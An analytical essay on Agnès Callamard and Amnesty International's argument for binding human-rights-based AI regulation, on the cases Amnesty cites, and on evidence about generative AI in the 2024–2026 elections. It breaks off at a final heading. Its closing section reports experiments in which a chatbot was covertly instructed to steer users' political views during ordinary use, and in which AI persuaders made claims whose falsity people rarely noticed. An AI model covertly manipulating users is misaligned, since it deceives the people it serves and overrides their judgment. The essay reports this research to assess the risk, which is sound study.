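# Agnès Callamard on human rights law, generative AI and the power of Big Tech

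## The case for governing AI by human rights law

Agnès Callamard is a French human rights activist and scholar who has been Secretary General of Amnesty International since March 2021. She was previously the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In that role she led an inquiry into the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and judged that a US drone strike on an Iranian general was unlawful. Before that she directed Article 19, a campaign group for freedom of expression, and then Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project, which keeps a database of court rulings on speech from around the world.

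Callamard argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through binding, enforceable law based on human rights. She does not think technology companies can police themselves. Amnesty takes the same position, often through its technology staff, and has published a good deal on AI without her name on it.

### Who owes what to whom

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A state respects a right by keeping its own officials from violating it, protects it by stopping companies and other private parties from violating it, and fulfils it by taking whatever positive steps people need to enjoy it. The most relevant treaty here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966. Only states can join the Covenant, so a worker whose employer's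 software has wrongly marked them for dismissal cannot bring a claim against the employer under it.

The duty to protect closes part of that gap. Clapham (2022) explains in *Non-state actors* that states have positive obligations to protect people from abuses by private bodies, and that they provide redress at the national level. In the worker's case, the state needs an employment or discrimination law that covers the employer. To fulfil the right to an effective remedy, it also needs a tribunal that can find out how the software produced its result and order compensation.

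Callamard's *The Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors*, a chapter in a 2019 book edited by Jørgensen, examines why the Covenant leaves companies in this indirect position. The chapter covers internet companies, not AI, but the legal question is the same. The diplomats who drafted Article 19, on freedom of expression, considered protecting speech only against government interference. They rejected that wording because private monopolies over the media could do as much damage, but they also declined to give private companies the same obligations as states. They settled on a phrase about the "special duties and responsibilities" of those who exercise free expression, which Callamard reads as leaving the state to deal with failures through regulation.

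That regulation must then pass the three-part test, which allows a restriction on speech only if it is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A similar test governs restrictions on several other rights. A few rights allow no restriction at all, including freedom from torture and the right to hold an opinion, which Article 19 also protects.

### The test applied to election deepfakes

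A hypothetical bill shows how much a government must do to meet the test. Suppose a parliament wants to stop deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, from misleading voters. Its bill would make it a crime to publish "misleading AI content likely to affect an election" and would heavily fine platforms that don't delete such content within 24 hours.

The bill would probably fail at the first step, which requires that people be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. "Misleading" could cover a satirical song in the prime minister's voice or a campaign poster with a computer-generated crowd, and officials would end up deciding after the fact whether it did.

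The bill does better on the second step. The Covenant permits restrictions that protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. A fake recorded announcement that polling day has moved interferes with people's right to vote, and a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe damages a reputation. But the bill as drafted would also protect ministers from embarrassment, which is not a permitted aim.

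The third step is to ask whether something milder would work, such as a label or a prompt correction, and what the 24-hour deadline would do in practice. In 2011 Frank La Rue, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, warned that companies facing liability tend to delete too much, to be safe. In the 2019 chapter Callamard raised a similar worry about a 2017 German law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" hate speech and set fines of five to fifty million euros. She left open whether the law would lead platforms to remove legitimate speech or bring some coherence to a piecemeal system.

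A narrower bill would stand a better chance. It could cover only realistic synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered with AI), and only where the publisher knows the material is fake and means to deceive voters. Parody and news reporting would be exempt. A judge would order removal, the publisher could appeal, and a platform would be fined only for ignoring the order. Parliament could still require companies to label synthetic media and answer complaints. Even this version would pass only if evidence showed that such fakes do enough harm to justify it and that labels alone would not remedy the harm.

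So under this test, the state can impose duties on the company, but only within limits. The legal scholar Molly Land, whose work Callamard draws on, goes further. She reads the law as requiring a platform to justify refusing a speaker by the same test if the platform is so dominant that its refusal leaves the speaker without a meaningful audience. Under the more cautious prevailing view, the legal obligation stays with the state.

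### Why a voluntary code is not enough

If Parliament instead passed no bill and left deepfakes to the platforms' own rules, the companies could change those rules. In February 2025, according to Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, Google revised ethical guidelines that had kept its AI from being used for surveillance and weapons. People who had relied on the old guidelines could point to no legal duty requiring Google to keep them.

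Government involvement does not necessarily change this. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. The companies assessed complaints under their own community standards and, "where necessary", national law. Jørgensen objects that this lets companies, rather than courts, decide what is legal.

Enforcement is the next problem, because the company also monitors its own compliance. When Jørgensen interviewed staff at Google and Facebook, they described human rights mainly as something to protect from governments. Few would discuss how their own business model, which depends on personal data, might affect privacy. Callamard found the same focus on governments in the Global Network Initiative, a body that internet companies, campaigners and academics set up in 2008. Its members promised to resist government demands but said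 little about their own decisions to remove speech, and the companies' transparency reports at the time left out those removals.

Binding law also gives people harmed by a platform a way to challenge it in court. Facebook suspended the account of a French teacher named Durand-Baissas after he posted a picture of Gustave Courbet's nude *L'Origine du monde*. The company argued that only a court in California could hear the dispute, and that French consumer law did not apply because the service was free. An appeal court in France rejected both arguments in 2016. The teacher got a hearing because of a consumer law that Facebook had not written and could not amend. Under a voluntary code, he could at most have filed a complaint with the company. American law would probably not have helped either, because courts there treat a platform's decision to remove content as constitutionally protected speech.

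In 2019 Callamard called internet companies' attempts to regulate content by human rights principles "at best naive and amateurish and at worst irresponsible". But she did not reject self-regulation altogether, and had herself founded a self-regulatory body for aid agencies in 2001. Her chapter ends with two options. The first is "meaningful" self-regulation, modelled on the private security industry. Firms there signed a code in 2010, and three years later an association in Geneva, with governments and civil society on its board, took on oversight. It developed procedures for certifying and monitoring firms and handling complaints. Callamard complained that the internet companies had built nothing like it. The second option is an international treaty, which she thought would be harder to achieve and, with populist governments in power, likely to reduce the protection of rights.

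By late 2023 Callamard was speaking for Amnesty, and her emphasis had moved to legislation. As the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They objected to "un-tested norms" and preferred "compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct", ANSA (2023) reported. Callamard responded in Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), calling "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had used for years to escape accountability. She urged lawmakers to write human rights protections into law before the EU's political term ended in 2024.

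The statement calls the choice a false one but gives no evidence on what compliance would cost, which was part of the three governments' worry about burdening companies. Callamard's examples are stronger. States were already using AI to assess welfare claims, watch public spaces and predict who would commit a crime, and the people affected had not agreed to any code of conduct. She had already criticised state surveillance that March, in an Al Jazeera article that called French plans for AI surveillance at the Olympics "dangerous". Amnesty International (2026) cites the article in a submission to the UN.

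Callamard appears to have made no public statement on the big intergovernmental AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Paris in February 2025. Damini Satija, who works on technology at Amnesty, commented before each. Before Bletchley, Amnesty International UK quoted Satija as saying that the agenda favoured the industry. Before Paris, Satija urged governments not to be swayed by corporate interests, in a statement from Amnesty International (2025). Amnesty itself made a more legal complaint about the declaration that twenty-eight governments signed at Bletchley. The declaration mentioned the protection of rights, but Amnesty International's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* called this "mere lip service" because the text left out the governments' existing obligations. Anne Savinel-Barras, the president of Amnesty's French section, signed a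 joint statement before the Paris summit, published by the European Civic Forum as *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system of exploitation*, that called for "binding frameworks".

In 2023 Amnesty urged companies developing generative AI to carry out human rights due diligence at once rather than wait for legislation. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code after training on large collections of existing material. Due diligence is a company's process for finding, preventing and accounting for the harm it does to human rights. A chatbot's maker, for example, might check the training data for personal information, test the answers for discrimination, fix any problems and publish the results. In July 2023 Amnesty also signed AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023), which asked for urgent action from governments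 and companies.

Asking companies to carry out human rights due diligence is somewhat at odds with not trusting them to regulate themselves. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard under which states must protect rights and companies should respect them. Google and Facebook had both committed to the Principles, but Jørgensen found that they assessed human rights risks only where a government was interfering with their business. Due diligence makes sense as a voluntary stopgap, but it has most of the weaknesses of the codes unless a law makes it compulsory.

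### The objection that treaties bind only states

Critics of this approach say that human rights treaties were made for governments and place no obligations on companies, so social media platforms cannot apply them. In Tech Policy Press, Stefania Di Stefano replies that this objection relies on a traditional view of international law, which sharply separates states from everyone else and binding rules from non-binding ones. Callamard made a related argument in 2019, pointing to courts and legal scholars who had begun to hold private bodies directly responsible for the gravest abuses.

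That reply shows where the law may be going, but the critics are mostly right about where it stands now. Callamard concedes this when she reports the prevailing view that companies have no human rights obligations in the legal sense.

A second reply seems stronger to me than it would if it needed any new theory of international law.

According to this argument, human rights treaties bind states, but states can turn the treaties' norms into domestic duties that bind companies. States' duty to protect human rights already requires them to regulate companies.

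The same reply answers most of the complaint that human rights norms are too general to guide an engineer. The right to privacy does not specify how long to keep a chat log or what error rate is tolerable in a face-matching system, but statutes, regulators' codes and technical standards make general rights specific in stages. Tech Policy Press, introducing the series that includes Di Stefano's article, notes that human rights impact assessments now play a role in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

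A British parliamentary committee has shown how human rights law might translate into rules for AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator after taking more than 70 written submissions. It found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee proposes due diligence duties along the whole supply chain, graded by each company's role and the gravity of the risk. Some uses would need prior approval and others would be illegal. The committee also says that merely having a "human in the loop" does not make an automated decision a human one, a rule specific enough for engineers to use when designing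 a system.

The objection still holds in part. Legislators and standards bodies make most of the choices before an instruction reaches the engineer, and human rights law mainly rules out some of the options. The reply also depends on a state that is willing and able to act. Many of the dominant internet companies are American, and Callamard's chapter records that the United States has argued since 1995 that the Covenant protects only people who are both within its territory and under its authority. In 2013 the US Supreme Court made it harder to sue companies in US courts over abuses abroad. If an American company's chatbot harms someone in a small country, that person may have a right but no effective way to enforce it.

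### What binds whom in December 2026

The UN Guiding Principles are soft law, meaning they state expectations but do not legally bind companies. Callamard notes that they can gain legal force over time when courts cite them, legislatures copy them or businesses write them into contracts. A treaty on business and human rights would go further. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate one in 2014, but the text is still a draft and creates no legal duties.

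The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI. Amnesty International welcomed the drafting of this Framework Convention as the first binding human rights instrument on AI, and pressed for strong enforcement. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. It binds only states that ratify it, so it affects companies through those states' domestic measures. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to the private sector or address the risks by other means.

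The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places duties directly on companies, including foreign ones that sell AI systems in the Union. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

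Amnesty's staff never considered the Act sufficient. In *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman (2024) thought the political agreement went some way towards protecting people but failed the most marginalised. When the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, Amnesty's adviser Mher Hakobyan criticised it on basic human rights grounds (Amnesty International, *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies*, 2024).

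Britain has no dedicated AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 that existing statutes apply mainly when somebody puts a system to use, and that regulators cannot test or block a system before its release. Developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

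The minister has since accepted much of the case against self-regulation. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The measures that followed were stronger cyber defences, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and possible changes to a cyber security bill. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing dedicated legislation at home. Such an agreement would be between governments, and Parliament would still have to pass an act to impose a duty on companies in Britain or give injured people a claim.

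## The warnings in Amnesty's 2023/24 annual report

Amnesty published its annual report, *The State of the World's Human Rights*, on 24 April 2024. It contains entries on 155 countries, five regional overviews, a global analysis and a preface by Callamard. The preface and the quotations in the press release are Callamard's words. The unsigned global analysis gives Amnesty's view and focuses on four problems: the treatment of civilians in war, the backlash against the rights of women and LGBTI people, the effect of economic crises and climate change on marginalised people, and the threats from new and existing technologies.

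The press treated AI as a minor part of the story. Euronews (2024) led with the near-breakdown of international law. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) discussed technology only in its last two paragraphs.

### Backwards past 1948, forwards into AI

In her preface, *Reflections from the Secretary General on the state of human rights*, Callamard borrows the plot of the film *Back to the Future*. She writes that the world is hurtling back past 1948, the year of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while also speeding "into a future overtaken by Big Tech and unregulated generative artificial intelligence". Callamard and Amnesty usually use "Big Tech" to mean the largest technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

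Callamard describes the world as going back in time, first to 1985. V-Dem, a political science research centre, had found that the number of people living in democracies had fallen to its 1985 level. She then goes back further, to the time before 1948, when states had not yet made the promises that followed the Holocaust. Her main example is Gaza, where 21,600 Palestinians had died by the end of 2023 in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel. She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's protection of the Myanmar military, and accuses the United States and some European leaders of helping to dismantle rules that their own countries had designed.

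In the preface, under the heading "The future we don't want", Callamard writes that the early arrival of "ChatGPT-4" (OpenAI's model GPT-4) and similar tools had pushed the world forward faster than expected. The prospects, she says, were "chilling indeed" if the technological abuses of 2023 were "anything to go by". The abuses she lists involve social media, facial recognition, border surveillance and spyware. None involves generative AI, so she is openly extrapolating from older technologies.

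The press release makes the link to international law clearer. In it, Callamard warns that generative AI, facial recognition and spyware could end up "scaling up and supercharging violations of international law and human rights" (Amnesty International, 2024). On this argument, a government that already tracks protesters, or a militia that already incites attacks on a minority, could use these technologies to do the same to more people at less cost.

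Conversely, Callamard also argues that weak international rules leave technology companies free to profit without oversight. She told the Associated Press that three superpowers on the UN Security Council had "emptied out international law of its ability to protect people". This is a less convincing explanation for the state of AI law, because a deadlocked Security Council does not stop a parliament from regulating chatbots. The European Parliament had adopted the AI Act six weeks earlier.

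The argument works better for autonomous weapons, because they could leave life-and-death decisions to algorithms and states would have to agree to restrain them. In the global analysis, Amnesty International notes that the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons in December 2023 and that the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Callamard does not mention them in the preface or the press release.

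The global analysis is also more cautious than the press release about generative AI. Amnesty writes that the technology "may create opportunities" but, without adequate regulation, may worsen risks in welfare, education, employment, privacy and online safety. It could entrench racial inequality, increase surveillance and spread more hateful content. For this list, Amnesty cites only its own statement from June 2023. In the press release, Amnesty says that generative AI already "has transformed the scale of the threat" from spyware, state automation and social media algorithms, but the global analysis contains no example of this.

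### How a fake could reach voters

Several of Callamard's quotations in the press release together describe a chain of causes behind her warning about elections. For example, a week before a vote, someone who wanted to turn pensioners in one region against a candidate could use a voice-cloning tool to fake a recording of the candidate promising to cut pensions. Callamard says that such tools can produce synthetic images, audio and video "in seconds" and "target specific audience groups at scale".

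A generator can easily make ten versions of the recording for ten kinds of voter, but the faker needs a social media platform to find the pensioners and reach them.

Platforms have this information because of what Amnesty calls their surveillance-based business model. A company such as Meta, which owns Facebook, collects data on what people do on its free service, builds profiles of them and sells advertisers access to the people they want to reach. The longer someone stays, the more data the company gathers and the more advertising it can show. It therefore ranks posts largely by "engagement", meaning how much people are likely to react to them.

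Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes how Facebook rebuilt its news feed, from December 2017, around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". The company presented this as a fix, but Amnesty concludes that the new measure still measured engagement, because it rewarded posts that drew comments and reactions, and inflammatory posts tend to draw the most. More people then see the post, and some of them comment too. Callamard calls this an "endless and dangerous feedback loop". In the pensions example, people who angrily reply that the recording is fake might help it to spread.

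The candidate now needs someone with the power to act before polling day. Callamard says that "electoral regulation has yet to catch up with this threat", but gives no example of a country or a rule. Her general worry is reasonable, because an election law that covers posters and broadcasts may not cover an anonymous recording, and a court ruling after the vote comes too late to help the candidate.

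Callamard partly blames the lack of regulation on an "increasingly powerful anti-regulation lobby driven and financed by Big Tech actors". The press release gives no figures for this lobby and does not identify the companies or the bills they opposed. Regulation is also delayed because it is hard to draft a law against deepfakes that does not restrict legitimate speech.

The best-supported part of this chain of events is the platforms' role in spreading harmful material, for which Amnesty had evidence from earlier conflicts. Callamard does not estimate how many voters who saw a fake recording would believe it or change their vote because of it, and this had mostly yet to be tested in the 2024 elections.

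Amnesty's examples of countries at risk have little to do with generative AI. For the United States, the press release describes harassment of LGBTI people and threats over abortion on social media. For India, it describes spyware on journalists' phones and platforms that had become "political battlefields". The global analysis adds, in a single sentence, that generative AI worsens the risks of political disinformation.

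### Facebook in Ethiopia

The closest precedent for the election warning is the war in northern Ethiopia between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region, which began in November 2020 and lasted two years. Between February and July 2023, Amnesty studied Facebook's role in the war. It analysed the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Congress. It also interviewed six affected people and nine experts, including journalists and content moderators, and described four cases in detail.

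One case involved Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. In October 2021, posts on a Facebook page with 50,000 followers showed his picture and home address and accused him of being corrupt and supporting the Tigrayan side. His son Abrham told Amnesty International (2023) that he reported the posts repeatedly but got no answer. On 3 November, gunmen followed Amare home from the university and shot him dead at his gate. Eight days after the killing, Facebook replied that the posts broke its rules and that it had removed them.

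The internal documents show that Meta knew it was unprepared. In 2021 the company rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored its capacity to deal with violent content there at zero out of three. Meta could moderate content in four of the 85 languages Ethiopians speak. Another document suggests that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted the wide use of measures to slow the spread of harmful posts where they would greatly reduce engagement.

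Amnesty concludes that Meta "contributed" to abuses against Tigrayans. Callamard said the same and blamed the company's "content-shaping algorithms and data-hungry business model". Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company contributes to a harm if its acts or omissions materially increase the risk of it, even if they would not have been enough to cause it alone. Amnesty therefore did not have to show that Amare would have lived if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

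Amnesty infers that Facebook's algorithms must have helped to spread particular posts, because they decide what users see. That is true, but it does not show how much further the posts travelled than they would have in a simple chronological feed. Amare's case is better evidence of poor moderation than of algorithmic amplification. If Facebook had acted on his son's reports, it would have taken down the address whatever the algorithm was doing.

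Meta told Amnesty that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the findings and could not respond fully because of a lawsuit in Kenya. Amnesty discloses that it is an interested party in that case and that one of the two people suing Meta is an Amnesty employee whom the researchers interviewed for the study.

The Ethiopian case also complicates the forecast about generative AI. Facebook already had plenty of hateful posts for its algorithms to spread. The prime minister wrote one that called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer", and users shared it more than 8,000 times. Where people already write so much incitement themselves, a tool that produces more in seconds may add less than Callamard's warning suggests. It could matter more where it can convincingly fake something that ordinary propaganda cannot, such as a candidate's voice.

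### Welfare in Serbia

Serbia's Social Card law, in force since March 2022, set up a registry that collects data on welfare claimants from government databases. When the records appear to conflict with the eligibility rules, the registry flags the case and a social worker decides what to do.

Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) draws on interviews with 21 recipients who had lost support after the law took effect, the case files of five people who had appealed, and conversations with social workers, officials and campaigners. One recipient, whom Amnesty calls Mirjana, had lost her daughter. A human rights organisation paid about 170 euros into Mirjana's account towards the funeral. The registry flagged the money as income, and her benefits stopped. She won them back on her second appeal, after months without support.

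These interviews show how the system can fail, but not how often, since Amnesty spoke only to recipients who had lost their benefits. The number of people receiving assistance fell by 35,000 between March 2022 and August 2023, but Amnesty says it is unclear how many of them lost benefits because of the registry. It wrote "possibly thousands" in both the study and the global analysis, but dropped "possibly" from the press release. Context's independent report, *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out*, supports the general complaint with the case of a single mother in Belgrade who lost her benefits, and cites campaigners who put the number affected in the thousands.

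The Serbian authorities rejected Amnesty's findings. According to Daily Sabah, the government had called the Social Card merely a "legal source of facts" and denied that an algorithm was deciding claims. A social worker does formally make the final decision, but several recipients told Amnesty that social workers had said they could do nothing because the new system had decided. Amnesty found that the authorities had not trained staff to question the information in the registry.

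This is useful evidence about automation in government, but it relates only loosely to AI. As Amnesty describes it, the registry compares records with fixed rules. A generative system would bring different risks, such as inventing a fact about a claimant, but staff could easily defer to it in the same way.

### Facial recognition and spyware

In September 2020, Amnesty asked the New York police for records of their surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The police refused, and the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and a law firm sued on Amnesty's behalf. Amnesty International's *USA* reported at the time that a judge ordered the police in 2022 to hand over about 2,700 documents on facial recognition.

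The annual report says that the police revealed in 2023 how they had used facial recognition on the protests. The documents became public in November 2025. According to JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal ‘surveillance abuses’*, they show that police repeatedly used facial recognition against people engaged in political expression or everyday activity. Research by Amnesty and its partners in 2022 had pointed to discrimination. According to Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), it found that New Yorkers in areas with a greater risk of police stop-and-frisk also faced more facial recognition.

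The West Bank study, Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid*, covers Hebron and East Jerusalem. At checkpoints in Hebron, a system called Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces, adds people to a database without their consent and helps determine whether they may pass. In Jerusalem's Old City, a camera network called Mabat 2000 lets the police identify protesters and follow people through their daily lives. Researchers visited both cities in May and June 2022, interviewed residents and used testimony from Israeli soldiers. In an Amnesty statement, Callamard said Israel was using such tools to "supercharge segregation and automate apartheid".

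Amnesty could not confirm which companies supplied the facial recognition. It did not approach Israeli officials during the research because of the risks to its researchers, and it had received no reply to its April 2023 letter by the time it published. The Israeli military later said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", as reported in The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

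The disagreement is over necessity and proportionality, the last part of the three-part test. Amnesty accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but considers the way Israel carried them out grossly disproportionate and discriminatory. It goes further on facial recognition that identifies a person by searching a database of many faces, which it regards as mass surveillance and incompatible with human rights law anywhere.

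The remaining example is Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to the contents of a target's phone. Amnesty says its research in 2023 helped uncover Pegasus attacks on journalists and civil society in Armenia, the Dominican Republic, India and Serbia. These are serious abuses, but Pegasus is hacking software, so it is relevant to an argument about generative AI only as an example of governments' broader failure to regulate surveillance technology.

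That broader point is the strongest support for Callamard's forecast. In these cases, companies or governments used a powerful system without adequate safeguards, and the people affected struggled to find out what it had done or to get a remedy. Nothing about generative AI makes those failures less likely. But the cases cannot show how much more harm the new tools would do, or whether any of it would occur in elections.

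### What Amnesty asked governments to do

In the press release, Amnesty credits the EU's Digital Services Act, which it calls "imperfect and incomplete", with having "triggered a much-needed global debate on AI regulation". This is odd credit to give a law about platforms, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. That act is relevant to the election warning because it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their ranking systems pose to elections. But it places no general duties on companies that make image generators or voice-cloning tools.

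In the report's global analysis, Amnesty describes the Digital Services Act as the first comprehensive regulation of Big Tech, and the AI Act as a missed opportunity that might even help legitimise surveillance by police and migration authorities. Amnesty also gives examples of regulators acting against the surveillance-based business model. In July 2023 the EU's top court ruled against Meta over it, and soon afterwards Norway ordered the company to stop showing people advertisements based on their online activity and estimated location.

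Amnesty made specific demands about the older technologies. It wanted governments to ban highly invasive spyware and facial recognition immediately, and to address the harms of the surveillance-based business model. On AI more generally, it asked for "robust legislative and regulatory steps", a phrase Callamard repeated in the press release. Neither named a specific rule for generative AI, such as labels on synthetic media, safety tests before release or liability for developers, so a government could have passed a weak labelling law and claimed to have done what Amnesty asked.

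## Generative AI in elections from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 elections came soon after Callamard's warning, and she was right that fakes would be cheap to make. PolitiFact reports that the best-known fake of the year, a recording in Joe Biden's voice, took a New Orleans street magician 20 minutes to make and cost one dollar. But fakes were not as widespread that year as many people had expected, and researchers found no election that a fake had clearly decided.

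### Counting the fakes

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same material without AI, using actors or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

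A press database only contains what journalists noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many entries may be missing. Their better evidence is that the News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found "cheap fakes" made by ordinary editing seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. Missing entries could explain these ratios only if fact-checkers overlook AI fakes more often than cheap fakes, which is possible.

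The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only fakes that went viral. It confirmed 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET (2024). King's College London (2024) describes an earlier study by the institute that found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the true share may be higher.

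The institute found more viral disinformation in the US presidential campaign, though still a moderate amount. In January 2025, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that, overall, the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it. Carr and Köhler (2024) reached much the same view in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, written for the Munich Security Conference.

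### Who spread them

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation has always been harder to distribute than to make, and that AI does not make distributing it easier.

The Turing Institute's tracking of three prominent American deepfakes mostly supports this. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the ten most influential accounts sharing a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its top ten spreaders included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all reporting that it was false.

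Platforms did carry the fakes, as Callamard expected, but in these cases famous users did more to spread them than precise targeting of susceptible voters did.

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, the Biden recording reached thousands of voters by phone, with no need for a social media platform. The imitation voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people would believe the president was calling them personally. That seems a little unfair, since campaigns routinely send out recorded messages from candidates. They are more convincing when they say that a human impersonator could have made the same recording.

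The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden call, $6 million for disguising the number it came from, an offence that has nothing to do with AI. In February 2024 the FCC also ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, a change that the security firm Nisos attributes to the call. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer claimed to have been alerting the country to the dangers of AI, and argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it. A jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025.

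People who say that technology overturned an election most often cite Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Intelligence files that the president had declassified described a coordinated network of TikTok accounts, paid influencers, and campaign videos that TikTok had not labelled as political. The European Commission then opened an investigation into TikTok under the Digital Services Act.

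The court's ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of "artificial intelligence" but did not identify a deepfake or explain what the AI had done. The files also contain much more about accounts and payments than about generated content. Romania is therefore decent evidence for Callamard's worry about recommendation algorithms but weak evidence for her worry about generative AI. Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign won. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

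### Can AI change a voter's mind?

Generative AI can persuade people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

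Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after eight hours of paid preparation, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching from the same AI made no significant difference to the debaters' results. The gap closed when the AI was forced to write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The accuracy of those claims had little effect on persuasion, and people could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

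The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and tried to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control, professional canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the donation effect had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore gain more from persuading people a week before polling day than several months earlier.

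The larger problem is getting people to have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

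If support for a payment of $1,500 a month is counted as a vote, the eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Even with features added to steer people towards economics, four in ten participants in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. This only partly explains the small effect, because those who did see the message barely changed their views either. The message was usually a passing remark of about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

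I find this the more useful of the two experiments for judging elections. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect opinions to shift less in a prominent election. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Neither experiment tested a fake recording of a candidate, which was the danger Callamard described. Such a recording can mislead people without any argument, by making them believe that something happened.

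### The 2026 midterms

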